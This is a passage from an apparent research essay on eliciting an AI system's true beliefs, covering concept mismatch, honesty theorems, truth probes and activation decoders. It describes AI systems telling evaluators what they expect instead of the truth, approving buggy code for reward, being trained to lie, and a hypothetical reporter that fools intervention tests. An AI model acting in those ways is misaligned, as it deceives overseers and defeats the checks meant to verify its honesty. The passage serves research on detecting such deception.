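The physicist could answer about heat, answer about temperature, explain the distinction before answering, or decline to answer. She could also work out what the Florentine himself would conclude and tell him that. We can ask whether each reply is true, whether it reports what she believes, and whether it leaves him with a true belief.

| Reply | True? | Reports her belief? | Leaves him with a true belief? |
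|---|---|---|---|
| "The litre" (for heat) | yes, counting from 0 °C | yes | about melting snow, but not about the thermometer |
| "The cup" (for temperature) | yes | yes | about the thermometer, but perhaps not about melting snow |
| Explain the distinction first | yes | yes | yes, if he follows the explanation |
| Decline | makes no claim | no | no, he keeps whatever belief he had |
| "The cup" (what he would conclude) | yes, of temperature | no | only where his own conclusion was right |

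If she says "the litre", he will expect the alcohol to rise higher there, try it, and decide that she is wrong. If she says "the cup", he will accept it, but he may then expect the cup to melt more snow, unless he judges melting by the size of the source. If she declines to answer, she avoids saying something false, though he may think she doesn't know. If she explains and he understands, she does best on all three tests, but he may fit her words into his old idea of heat, as the Greek schoolchildren did with the turning Earth.

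"The cup" appears twice in the table because two procedures produce it. The physicist answers for temperature from her own beliefs about the water, but she predicts his conclusion from her beliefs about him. Suppose he saw someone take the cup off the fire but does not know that it has since stood in snow and cooled to 10 °C. She now believes that the litre has both the higher temperature and more heat, so if she answers from her own beliefs, she says "the litre" on either reading. If she predicts his conclusion, she still says "the cup", which is false on both readings.

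A human simulator answers by predicting what the questioner would conclude. Its answers can also sound the most natural to him, because they use "heat" exactly as he does and never conflict with what he expects. The answer "the litre" would sound like a mistake to him even when it was true. A questioner who judges honesty by how much sense the answers make would therefore tend to prefer the simulator.

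The physicist could also avoid the word "heat" and say, "The alcohol will rise higher in the cup, but the litre will melt more snow." He knows every word, and both predictions are true. If he only wanted to melt snow, that is enough. But she has not told him which has more heat, and he will wonder how the vessel with less heat can melt more snow. The reply also gives him no rule for other cases, such as warming a room at 20 °C, where the cup does more.

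### Two readings that the questioner cannot separate

The Florentine cannot tell the physicist whether he means heat or temperature, because he doesn't distinguish the two. An English speaker who says "bank" knows both meanings and can tell her which he intended. Camp (2002) argues in *Confusion* that mistaking two things for one is different from using an ambiguous word. He holds that confused claims are neither true nor false, although reasoning with them can still be valid.

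In *The Logic of Confusion*, MacFarlane discusses Camp's example of Fred, who has two big ants in his colony but thinks they are one ant, which he calls Charley. MacFarlane compares Fred's mind to a filing system with a single folder that receives information from two sources. Fred would be equivocating only if he had two folders and filed information carelessly.

To assess Fred's reasoning, Camp imagines two authorities who each take "Charley" to mean a different ant. For every simple sentence, each authority says yes, says no or gives no answer. We can do the same with "heat", letting one authority read it as quantity of heat and the other as temperature. They disagree about both "the litre has more heat than the cup" and "the cup has more heat than the litre", so each sentence gets the value "yes and no".

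MacFarlane points out a problem with joining two such sentences with "and". Both authorities would reject the claim that each vessel has more heat than the other, but Camp's rules give it the value "yes and no" when it should be a plain "no". Camp's rules also disallow the ordinary argument that one of the two vessels has more heat, it isn't the litre, so it's the cup. MacFarlane tentatively suggests treating each claim as true or false from a perspective. From either perspective, the combined claim is false and the ordinary argument is valid. This proposal keeps the readings separate, unlike Field's rule for Newton's "mass", which combines them into one verdict.

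Perspectives give the physicist a convenient way to record what she believes. She has no doubts about the water, and for the claim that the litre has more, she can write "false" under temperature and "true" under heat. But the headings rely on the distinction between heat and temperature, which the Florentine lacks, so she cannot simply show him the record.

### Empty terms and missing distinctions

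Some questions have no right direct answer, however we read them. Suppose Priestley asks a modern chemist whether the fresh air in a jar has room for phlogiston. If the chemist says "no" because there is no such substance, Priestley will expect a candle in the jar to go out at once, and it won't. If the chemist says "yes", Priestley will correctly expect the candle to burn, but the chemist will have said something he does not believe. An honest chemist has to reject the assumption that phlogiston exists and then add the useful information that the candle will burn for a while. The question about influenza and miasma, which Christiano and colleagues set aside, needs the same treatment.

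In other cases a direct answer is correct but leaves out something important. Suppose a nineteenth-century chemist asks a modern chemist whether a black lump is pure carbon, and the lump is pure carbon-14. "Yes" is true, matches what the modern chemist believes, and gives the questioner a true belief. But he may then grind up the lump and breathe in the dust, which is dangerously radioactive. He could not have asked about isotopes because he has no concept of them, but he would certainly have cared about the danger. The modern chemist can warn him without explaining isotopes, by adding that the dust from this particular lump will make him ill.

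An AI system may draw thousands of distinctions that its questioners lack, and it cannot mention them all. To choose which to mention, it has to predict what would matter to the person asking. An honest reporter therefore needs some of the same knowledge of people that a human simulator uses. But the honest reporter uses that knowledge to decide which distinctions to mention, and still takes its answer from its own model of the world.

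### Can a machine believe a sentence whose concepts it lacks?

Asking whether a reply reports the speaker's belief assumes that the speaker has a belief the questioner's words could express. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1979) questions this assumption for animals. He describes a dog, Fido, who watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard and then paws at the spot. We would naturally say that Fido believes there is a bone there. But Fido does not know what bones do in a body, and he could not tell a real one from a plastic one covered in flavoured soy protein. We would hesitate to say that a person this ignorant had any beliefs about bones.

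The philosopher David Armstrong had suggested that animal psychologists might, after generations of work, discover the exact content of a dog's belief about a bone. Stich supposes that they succeed in listing every property of shape, surface and chemistry that makes Fido treat something as a bone. The list would not help, because it is even less plausible that Fido believes there is an object with all those chemical properties in front of him, since only someone who knew chemistry could believe that. Researchers with a complete list of the inputs that activate some feature of a neural network would face the same difficulty. They could predict when the feature would be active and still have no sentence that expresses what the network believes.

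On Stich's analysis, we ordinarily expect a belief to play a certain role in perception, inference and action, and to have a content that we can state after the word "that". These properties go together in people like us but may not in animals, people from very different cultures, or automata. Stich thinks our concept of belief does not settle whether a state that plays the role but has no content we can state is a belief. He adds that there is no obvious way to call such a state true or false, since we cannot say what would make it true. Such a state could guide an AI's plans even though nobody could ask whether it was correct.

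In *A Content Theory of Belief* (1983), Stich argues that we judge similarity when we attribute beliefs. When we say that someone believes the cup has more heat, we are saying that their state is similar to the one that would normally lead us to say "the cup has more heat". The states can be similar in how they interact with perception, inference and behaviour, in the other beliefs that surround them, or in what their terms refer to. The context determines which similarity matters most. Stich imagines two quiz show producers who want to keep a child called Alice from winning. One warns the other not to ask about Einstein's equation, because Alice knows that *E* = *mc*². If we needed Alice to solve a problem with the equation, we would say that she doesn't know it.

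On this account, it can be right to say in one conversation that the physicist believes the cup has more heat, and wrong in another. Her belief is similar enough to the one the Florentine would express if he only wants to know where the thermometer will read higher, but not if he wants to melt snow. Likewise, a machine with no concept of a diamond might count as believing that the diamond is gone if its internal state leads it to expect an empty pedestal and a stone in the thief's pack. Anyone who reports what an AI believes should therefore say what the report is for, since a description accurate enough for one purpose may mislead for another.

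Stich was describing how people ordinarily talk about belief, but similarity of reference may count for less in their everyday judgements than he thought. Hewson presents experimental evidence that people favour a narrow account of belief, in which only what is in the believer's head matters.

### Beliefs without minds

The philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes "thought logging", a running record of an AI system's beliefs, goals and probabilities. A chess program's log might show the goal of winning and a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will achieve it. He argues that a list of active concepts would not be enough, because the concepts of killing and of humans are active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans".

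Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether machines have minds by widening the notion of belief. A thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. He calls such states generalised propositional attitudes. He also allows that some entries in a log might not be expressible in our language or the system's. We would then need new notation, which might still capture them imperfectly. A modern physicist writing a log of the Florentine's beliefs about heat would need something similar.

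According to Chalmers, theories of what a mental state represents mostly rely on two principles, one based on what the state carries information about and the other on how the system uses it. Many philosophers now combine them because neither seems sufficient alone. The two principles may give different results for the Florentine's "degree of heat". He bases what he records on a thermometer reading, which suggests temperature, but he also uses it to predict how much snow something will melt, which suggests quantity of heat. Combining the principles shows that his concept is connected to both, but does not give us a modern sentence that expresses his belief.

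Some critics say that language models have no beliefs because their answers change with the wording of the prompt. Chalmers replies that a system may have stable beliefs on some subjects and only context-relative ones on others, as people sometimes do. If a model answers the heat question with "the cup" in a conversation about thermometers and "the litre" in one about melting ice, it may instead have two stable beliefs and be answering a different question each time.

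A sceptic could reply that a machine's states do not come to be about the world just because we widen the notion of belief. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that language models learn only to predict tokens, the pieces of text they process, and that any implicit beliefs they have concern statistical correlations between tokens. On this view, a model that answers "the litre" has no belief about water to report. We could still ask whether the answer was true and what the questioner would conclude from it, but not whether it was sincere.

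The sceptic has weak grounds for inferring what a model's beliefs are about from its training task. The SmartVault's predictor is also trained only to predict footage, but it could not do so accurately after a theft without representing the tampering. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two strategies for arguing that language models have no minds, and finds neither decisive because both tend to rely on the conclusion they are meant to support.

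*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also offers some evidence from behaviour. It found that highly capable models are coherent enough that we can predict what they do by attributing beliefs to them, which was not always true of early models. It concedes that a sceptic could accept this result and still deny that the models believe anything. The result also leaves open whose concepts the beliefs involve. Christiano and colleagues warned that as models become harder to understand, it may become less clear whether they are explaining their own beliefs or predicting what a person would say. Either process could produce the same words, as the physicist's two ways of arriving at "the cup" show.

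### Questions with no faithful short answer

The Florentine has only three short answers to choose from: the litre has more heat, the cup has more, or they have the same. He may draw conclusions from any of them about both the thermometer and melting snow. If he does, "the litre" gives him a false belief about the thermometer, "the cup" a false belief about the snow, and "the same" a false belief about both. To leave him with only true beliefs, the physicist has to change the Florentine's concept of heat, or at least stop him from drawing one of the conclusions, and either takes some explaining.

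Stich reaches a similar conclusion about peoples whose beliefs differ greatly from ours. His example is the Nuer of East Africa, who reportedly believe that a cucumber used in certain rituals is an ox. An anthropologist can keep the Nuer's own terms and explain at length how the belief fits their other beliefs and practices. Stich says that when the differences are this great, there is "no shorter way" to describe how people think.

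The difficulty depends on the case as well as on the concept. If the litre were at 80 °C and the cup at 30 °C, "the litre" would be the right answer by either measure. The litre would give the higher thermometer reading, and it would melt more snow because it would hold 335 kJ and the cup 25 kJ. The Florentine could get a faithful short answer to his question for any pair of vessels in which the larger was also the hotter.

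The strongest objection is that the questions people most need an AI to answer are like the easy cases. Christiano and colleagues say that whether a camera shows what is really happening is not a "philosophically fraught" question. If the answer is no, the owners can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works. Practical questions about heat have also survived changes of theory. Water at 80 °C scalds a hand now as it did in 1660, whatever people think heat is. The concept of a diamond should be at least as robust, because we can see the stone, touch it, weigh it and sell it, and these checks nearly always agree.

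The usual signs of a diamond's presence agree in the cases people have met so far, but a system that searches through huge numbers of plans may find cases where they don't. Suppose a plan replaces the diamond with a synthetic one that passes every test. An owner who wants something to sell may be satisfied, but one who inherited the stone from her grandmother will not be. English speakers can already distinguish the same stone from one just like it, so the owner can say which she means. Even if a plan kept some of the signs and lost others in a combination nobody had a concept for, she could reject every plan that did not get a plain "yes". She would lose some good plans, but would not need a full translation of the machine's concepts. She would still need a reporter that did not say "yes" merely because she would have said it herself.

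The objection therefore works well for diamonds, but less well for questions whose terms depend more on theory. A surgeon before the germ theory of disease might have asked whether a knife was clean, meaning free of visible dirt. "Yes" could have been true in that sense even if the knife carried germs that would kill the patient. People who ask an AI whether a new drug is safe may be in the same position if its model distinguishes safe from unsafe in a way they have not thought of. They could reject any drug that does not get a plain "yes", as the owner does with plans, but the same rule would have let the surgeon use a contaminated knife that looked clean.

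## What methods for reading AI beliefs assume about concepts

To find out what an AI system believes, researchers can train it to answer questions honestly. They can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the system's internal activity whether a statement is true, or train a language model, called a decoder, to describe that activity in ordinary words. Human concepts enter honesty training through the questions, probes through the labels on their training examples, and decoders through the vocabulary they write with. All of these methods will produce an answer even if the system has no concept that matches the human one.

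### A definition of honesty

In the simplest form of honesty training, people ask an AI questions whose answers they can check and reward it for correct answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe this setting with causal influence diagrams. These are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node, one for an agent's decisions and one for its rewards. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can see when it decides.

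Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its diagram has nodes for sunshine and for measurements such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects the measurements, so arrows run from it to them. Arrows also run from the measurements and the question to the answer. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so no arrow runs from it to the reward. The AI may be able to infer sunshine from the measurements, but the developers cannot directly reward it for being right about sunshine.

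Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable in question. To define honesty, they use a second diagram that represents the agent's own model of the world. If the agent observes *o* and someone asks about a variable *Y*, the answer *y* is honest when

P(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every other value *y*′,

where P is the agent's own probability. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess, even if it is wrong. A football referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, and so overrules a correct call, is honest but not truthful. For an agent that is capable enough, and whose observations settle the matter, the two standards coincide. This is why one might hope to get honesty by rewarding truth.

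### Why correct feedback does not guarantee honesty

Friedl and colleagues add a node for an evaluator, either a person or an automatic check, to decide which answers are true. The agent gets a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. An agent that always gives this guess is an "evaluation simulator", a more general version of the human simulator.

Suppose first that the evaluator makes mistakes the agent can predict. For example, an engineer who grades an AI's judgements of code might nearly always approve code with a certain subtle bug. An AI that recognises the bug believes the code is incorrect, but it gets more reward by saying "correct". Every agent that maximises reward is then dishonest about such code.

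The main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some on other inputs, such as code written to deceive the evaluator. As with the direct translator and the human simulator, an agent that aims to say what is true and one that aims to match the evaluator both get full reward in training. Their answers differ only on inputs the evaluator would misjudge. A training method that does not distinguish between agents with perfect training performance may therefore produce the simulator. Hence no method that depends only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

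This result is weaker than the title suggests. It does not show that training will produce a simulator, or how often, and it applies only if training favours neither agent. Real training methods probably do favour some agents, such as those that need less computation, and the penalties that Christiano and colleagues proposed were meant to exploit this. The theorem shows that a bias or penalty of this kind is needed to favour the honest agent, because more correct feedback will not do so unless it covers the cases where the evaluator would make mistakes.

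### Questions that name no variable

The theorem assumes that the agent's model has the same variables as the real environment, and that every question names exactly one of them. Friedl and colleagues say they set aside ontology mismatch, and ask what an honest answer would be about "a variable which does not map to anything in your world model".

Honesty can fail even when both sides share every concept. When they do not, there is a further difficulty, because the definition of honesty may have nothing to apply to. If a Florentine asks a modern physicist for the "degree of heat" of a cup of water, her model has no variable *Y* with that name. It has separate variables for temperature and heat, each with its own most probable value, and the definition does not specify which one an honest agent should report. A simulator still has a clear target, the evaluator's best guess, because the Florentine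 has the concept and can say what he would conclude.

A milder version of this problem appears in experiments on honesty training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes training two Chinese models from the Qwen family on conversations in which an assistant's last answer is always honest. Ordinary chat data also raised the models' honesty scores. But a version of the same data from DeepSeek, another Chinese model, left the scores near their starting level, so the researchers suspect that the original data may have taught the models non-Chinese values instead. A model with those values and a model that has become more honest may give the same answers to questions about censored subjects, so a higher score on those questions does not show which of the two the training produced.

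### Probes that predict truth

A probe takes the list of numbers *x* that represents a network's activity and computes a score *u* · *x* + *b*. Researchers train it on statements that people have labelled true or false, adjusting *u* and *b* until true statements score higher than false ones. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method from work on image classifiers in 2018 to a 2023 study of truth in language models. Later researchers found that such probes could fail on sentences containing "not", and warned that the probes may detect something that only correlates with truth.

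The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round gets 0. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found values near 0 in early layers of the network for probes trained on sentences without "not" and tested on negated ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both kinds of sentence.

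Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes scored above 0.95 within each area, and a probe trained on one area generally worked in the others. They scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, or when the prompt told it to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against the user's expectations. A single probe trained on all these cases did about as well as the specialised ones.

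That probe may have found a general concept of truth in the model, or it may have combined several narrower ones. To test which directions the model uses, Ying and colleagues shifted the activity of a smaller Llama model along them. Most of the narrow directions made it favour correct answers more, while the general direction made it favour them less. The effects were small, and the test used only factual questions, which suited the narrow directions. Still, the result fits the idea that humans group under "true" several distinctions that the model represents separately.

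In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a probe can easily track the wrong thing. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. The true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same with an ally, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be measuring either. On rival trials they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to 1.

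One version of Gemma-2-9B learned through rewards to lie to the rival on every trial tested. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on these trials, so the information was clearly still there, although the probe may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. A probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006, which on its own could suggest that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from separating truth from the required answer.

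### Probing for density

Any two quantities that go together in the training examples can cause the same problem. Suppose a system represents weight and density separately, as *w* and *d*, with +1 for high and −1 for low. Researchers train a probe for density on large steel blocks and small aluminium ones, for which *w* = *d*. Suppose also that weight has *s* times as strong an effect on the system's activity as density does, so the probe receives *sw* and *d*. It computes

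*a*(*sw*) + *bd*.

Training usually penalises the sum of the squares of *a* and *b*. The penalty for reaching a given score on the training blocks is smallest when *a* and *b* are in the ratio *s* to 1, which makes the score proportional to *s*²*w* + *d*. A large steel block gets *s*² + 1, while a large aluminium one gets *s*² − 1.

If *s* = 1, the large aluminium block and the small steel one both score 0. The result looks like a single undifferentiated concept, although the system has two. If *s* = 3, the large aluminium block scores 8 and the large steel one 10, so a probe that the researchers call "density" mostly measures weight.

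Adding the conflicting blocks to the training set solves this if the system represents both quantities. If it represents only a blend, (*w* + *d*)/2, then the large aluminium block and the small steel one produce the same activity and no probe can tell them apart. If the probe still failed after retraining, that would be evidence of a fused concept, at least in the part of the network the researchers looked at.

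A successful probe would be weaker evidence that the system has a concept of density. The 3-year-olds in the study by Smith and colleagues could judge both size and weight, though few showed any sign of a concept of density. If a network represented the logarithms of weight and volume, a probe could subtract the second from the first to get the logarithm of density, even if the network itself never did.

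Probes have similar trouble with concepts that cut across each other. Ptolemy and Copernicus agree that Mars and Jupiter are planets and that Sirius is not, but they disagree about the Sun, the Moon and the Earth. A probe trained only on bodies they agree about could track either concept of a planet, and only testing it on the other three would show which. Someone who has only one of the two concepts would have no particular reason to run that test.

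### Decoders that put activity into words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activity. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers insert this activity into the oracle's prompt in place of some words, followed by a question in ordinary language. They train the oracle on questions with known answers, such as which words came next in the text or what instructions the other model had received.

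Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle can learn to leave things out. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. For copies trained only on this game, an oracle trained on the original model's activity named the exact word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word, and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same word. A probe could still detect the word inside the oracle that failed to name it. The oracle may have failed because the word was present throughout its training and so never helped it tell one example from another. A machine concept that is always active might go unreported in the same way.

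A question can also prompt an oracle to guess. The method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking no question. It trains two language models together, one to turn the activity *h* into a short text and the other to turn that text back into an estimate *ĥ* of the activity. Training reduces the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. The reconstructions scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activity and 1 is perfect.

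Users don't have to tell this decoder which concepts to look for, and it has found things they did not expect. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The decoder's texts mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In a separate test, an AI auditor with the decoder could find the hidden cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour without seeing the model's training data. Auditors with earlier tools had not reliably done this.

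Many of the decoder's claims are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the Opus 4.6 decoder's claims were right 64% of the time about the theme of a text, but only 24% of the time about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and trusting a claim more when it recurs at several points in the text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a different training method, based on preferences between descriptions, made a decoder substantially better.

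### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

Before the main training, this kind of decoder learns from summaries written by Claude, so that it starts out producing readable text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a decoder for the small model Qwen2.5-7B that started from false descriptions written by Claude instead. Although 99.3% of this decoder's claims were false or implausible, it reached a reconstruction score of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from ordinary summaries. Even the ordinary decoder's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training.

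The false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for a fair reconstruction. They may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the second model learned to decode. In that case, the words would carry information about the activity without having their usual meaning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing their decoder's output, translating it into French and reordering its points. None of these changes made the reconstructions much worse, so any hidden code did not depend on exact wording. But these tests would not detect false claims, because a paraphrase preserves them. If a decoder always wrote "dogs" when the text was about bread, a French translation would use *chiens* and allow an equally good reconstruction.

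Suppose we could use such a decoder on a member of the Florentine academy. It has to describe his single concept in its own vocabulary, so it might write "temperature" when he reads a thermometer and "heat" when he melts snow. We would then credit him with two concepts. It might instead write "temperature" every time. The second model would learn what the word stood for in these texts, but we would take it in the modern sense. The decoder could also write a longer description, or researchers could train it to use a new word, but people would still have to learn what the new word meant.

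We would not detect a missing concept from the reconstruction score. In the earlier example of a data set of weights and volumes, density accounted for only 5% of the variation, so a decoder could explain 80% of the variation and still omit density. We cannot tell from the score whether the unexplained 20% is noise or a concept that has no word.

### A set of tests for fused concepts

We could find out whether a system has fused weight and density by combining the tests that Smith and colleagues used on children. Across several tasks, we would ask the system about both quantities, using objects for which the correct answers differ. We would also check whether it relates the two quantities to each other and whether an unrelated earlier question changes its answers. The table shows the results to expect in each case.

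| What the system has | Conflicting objects, question about weight | Conflicting objects, question about density | Relates the two quantities | Effect of the previous question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both concepts | correct | correct | yes | small |
| Weight only | correct | follows weight | no | small |
| Both, with a false belief that they always go together | correct if it has direct evidence of weight | follows weight unless it has direct evidence of density | yes, wrongly | small |
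| One fused concept | sometimes follows density | sometimes follows weight | no | large |

No single column is enough, because a system with both concepts might still mix them up on an awkward task, as adults do.

Researchers have already tested truth probes on conflicting cases, such as the rival trials in Jayabahu's game and the prompts about a dishonest person. Tests of whether language models confuse a number's value with its spelling apply the same idea to the models' own answers. A version with metal blocks is still a proposal.

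Ying and colleagues tried each probe on many kinds of statement, which is a partial precedent for using several tasks to test one concept. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) likewise tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who say false things. For density, we also propose asking a system to sort blocks by material, predict which will float and choose the denser of two, and then comparing its answers with the readings of a probe and a decoder.

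The check on whether the system relates the two quantities is also a proposal, and it is harder to carry out with a language model than with a child. The model can reproduce the formula for density, weight divided by volume, from its training text. A better test would require the model to use the relation without naming it. For example, a system that predicts video could be shown a block sinking and tested on whether it predicts that half of the block will also sink.

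We could test for unsystematic switching by asking a system 200 times what a large aluminium block is made of, half the time after a question about lifting and half after one about materials. If the system relied on weight in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, the earlier question would be affecting which quantity it used. If it relied on weight in 40% of both, the errors would be more like noise. This test is also a proposal, and an experiment by Jayabahu shows how it could mislead if we applied it to probes. When he trained a new probe for each of 14 prompts, the probes' scores on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe used on all 14 prompts scored between 0.875 and 1.000, so most of the apparent switching came from the probes rather than the model.

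All these tests start from two concepts that people already have. To search for one that people lack, researchers could use Parisini and colleagues' frustration measure, though so far it has found only concepts that Parisini and colleagues had hidden themselves. Their simulations also suggest comparing a model restricted to a list of known concepts with an unrestricted one. The restricted model was less accurate when a hidden concept disturbed the relations among the known concepts than when it reinforced them, while the unrestricted model did about equally well in both cases. Researchers could infer from such a difference that something was missing from the list, but not what it was.

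### Intervening on the network

One reply to the impossibility theorem is that we do not have to rely on behaviour, because we can change a network's internal activity and see what follows. Nobody could do this with the Florentines. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using tools for inspecting a network's internals to provide feedback.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the decoder's text did. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in that text, turned both versions back into activity and added the difference to the model's own activity. Odd answers became more common. The edit did not specify which number to choose, so the result is good evidence that the decoder had described something the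 model was using.

A similar experiment could show whether weight and density are separate in a network, but we would have to raise the internal values for weight and volume by the same factor. If we raised weight alone, answers about density should change even in a network that separates the two, because a heavier block of the same volume is denser. Doubling both values for the 148 g steel block, which has a volume of about 18.5 cubic centimetres, gives 296 g and 37 cubic centimetres, so the density is still 8 grams per cubic centimetre. A network with two concepts should then change its answers about weight but not about density, while one with a fused concept should often change its answers about density too. That result would tell us that the network had a single concept, but we would still not have a word for it.

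Interventions are also less decisive when we do not know which part of the activity the model uses. Jayabahu added the direction found by his perfect probe to the activity of the lying Gemma model, and at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful. A larger change to a different model's activity had more effect, but he made the same change on every trial, so it may have just favoured one answer over the other without affecting anything that represented the truth.

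The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a worse possibility, in which training rewards a reporter for giving sensible answers after an intervention. The reporter could monitor one small part of the network and answer as a human simulator when that part looked normal. When someone had altered that part, the reporter would treat the alteration as a coded message about what to suppose, and work out what a person would conclude on that supposition. Its answers would be consistent and pass every test. The organisation invented this case to show that the method could fail. The risk is smaller when researchers intervene on a finished system and do not use the results for training.

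If they do use the results for training, the theorem may apply again. An evaluator who can see inside the network will make fewer mistakes than one who sees only its answers. But if that evaluator would still be wrong about some inputs outside the training set, and nothing else in training favors one agent over another, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.
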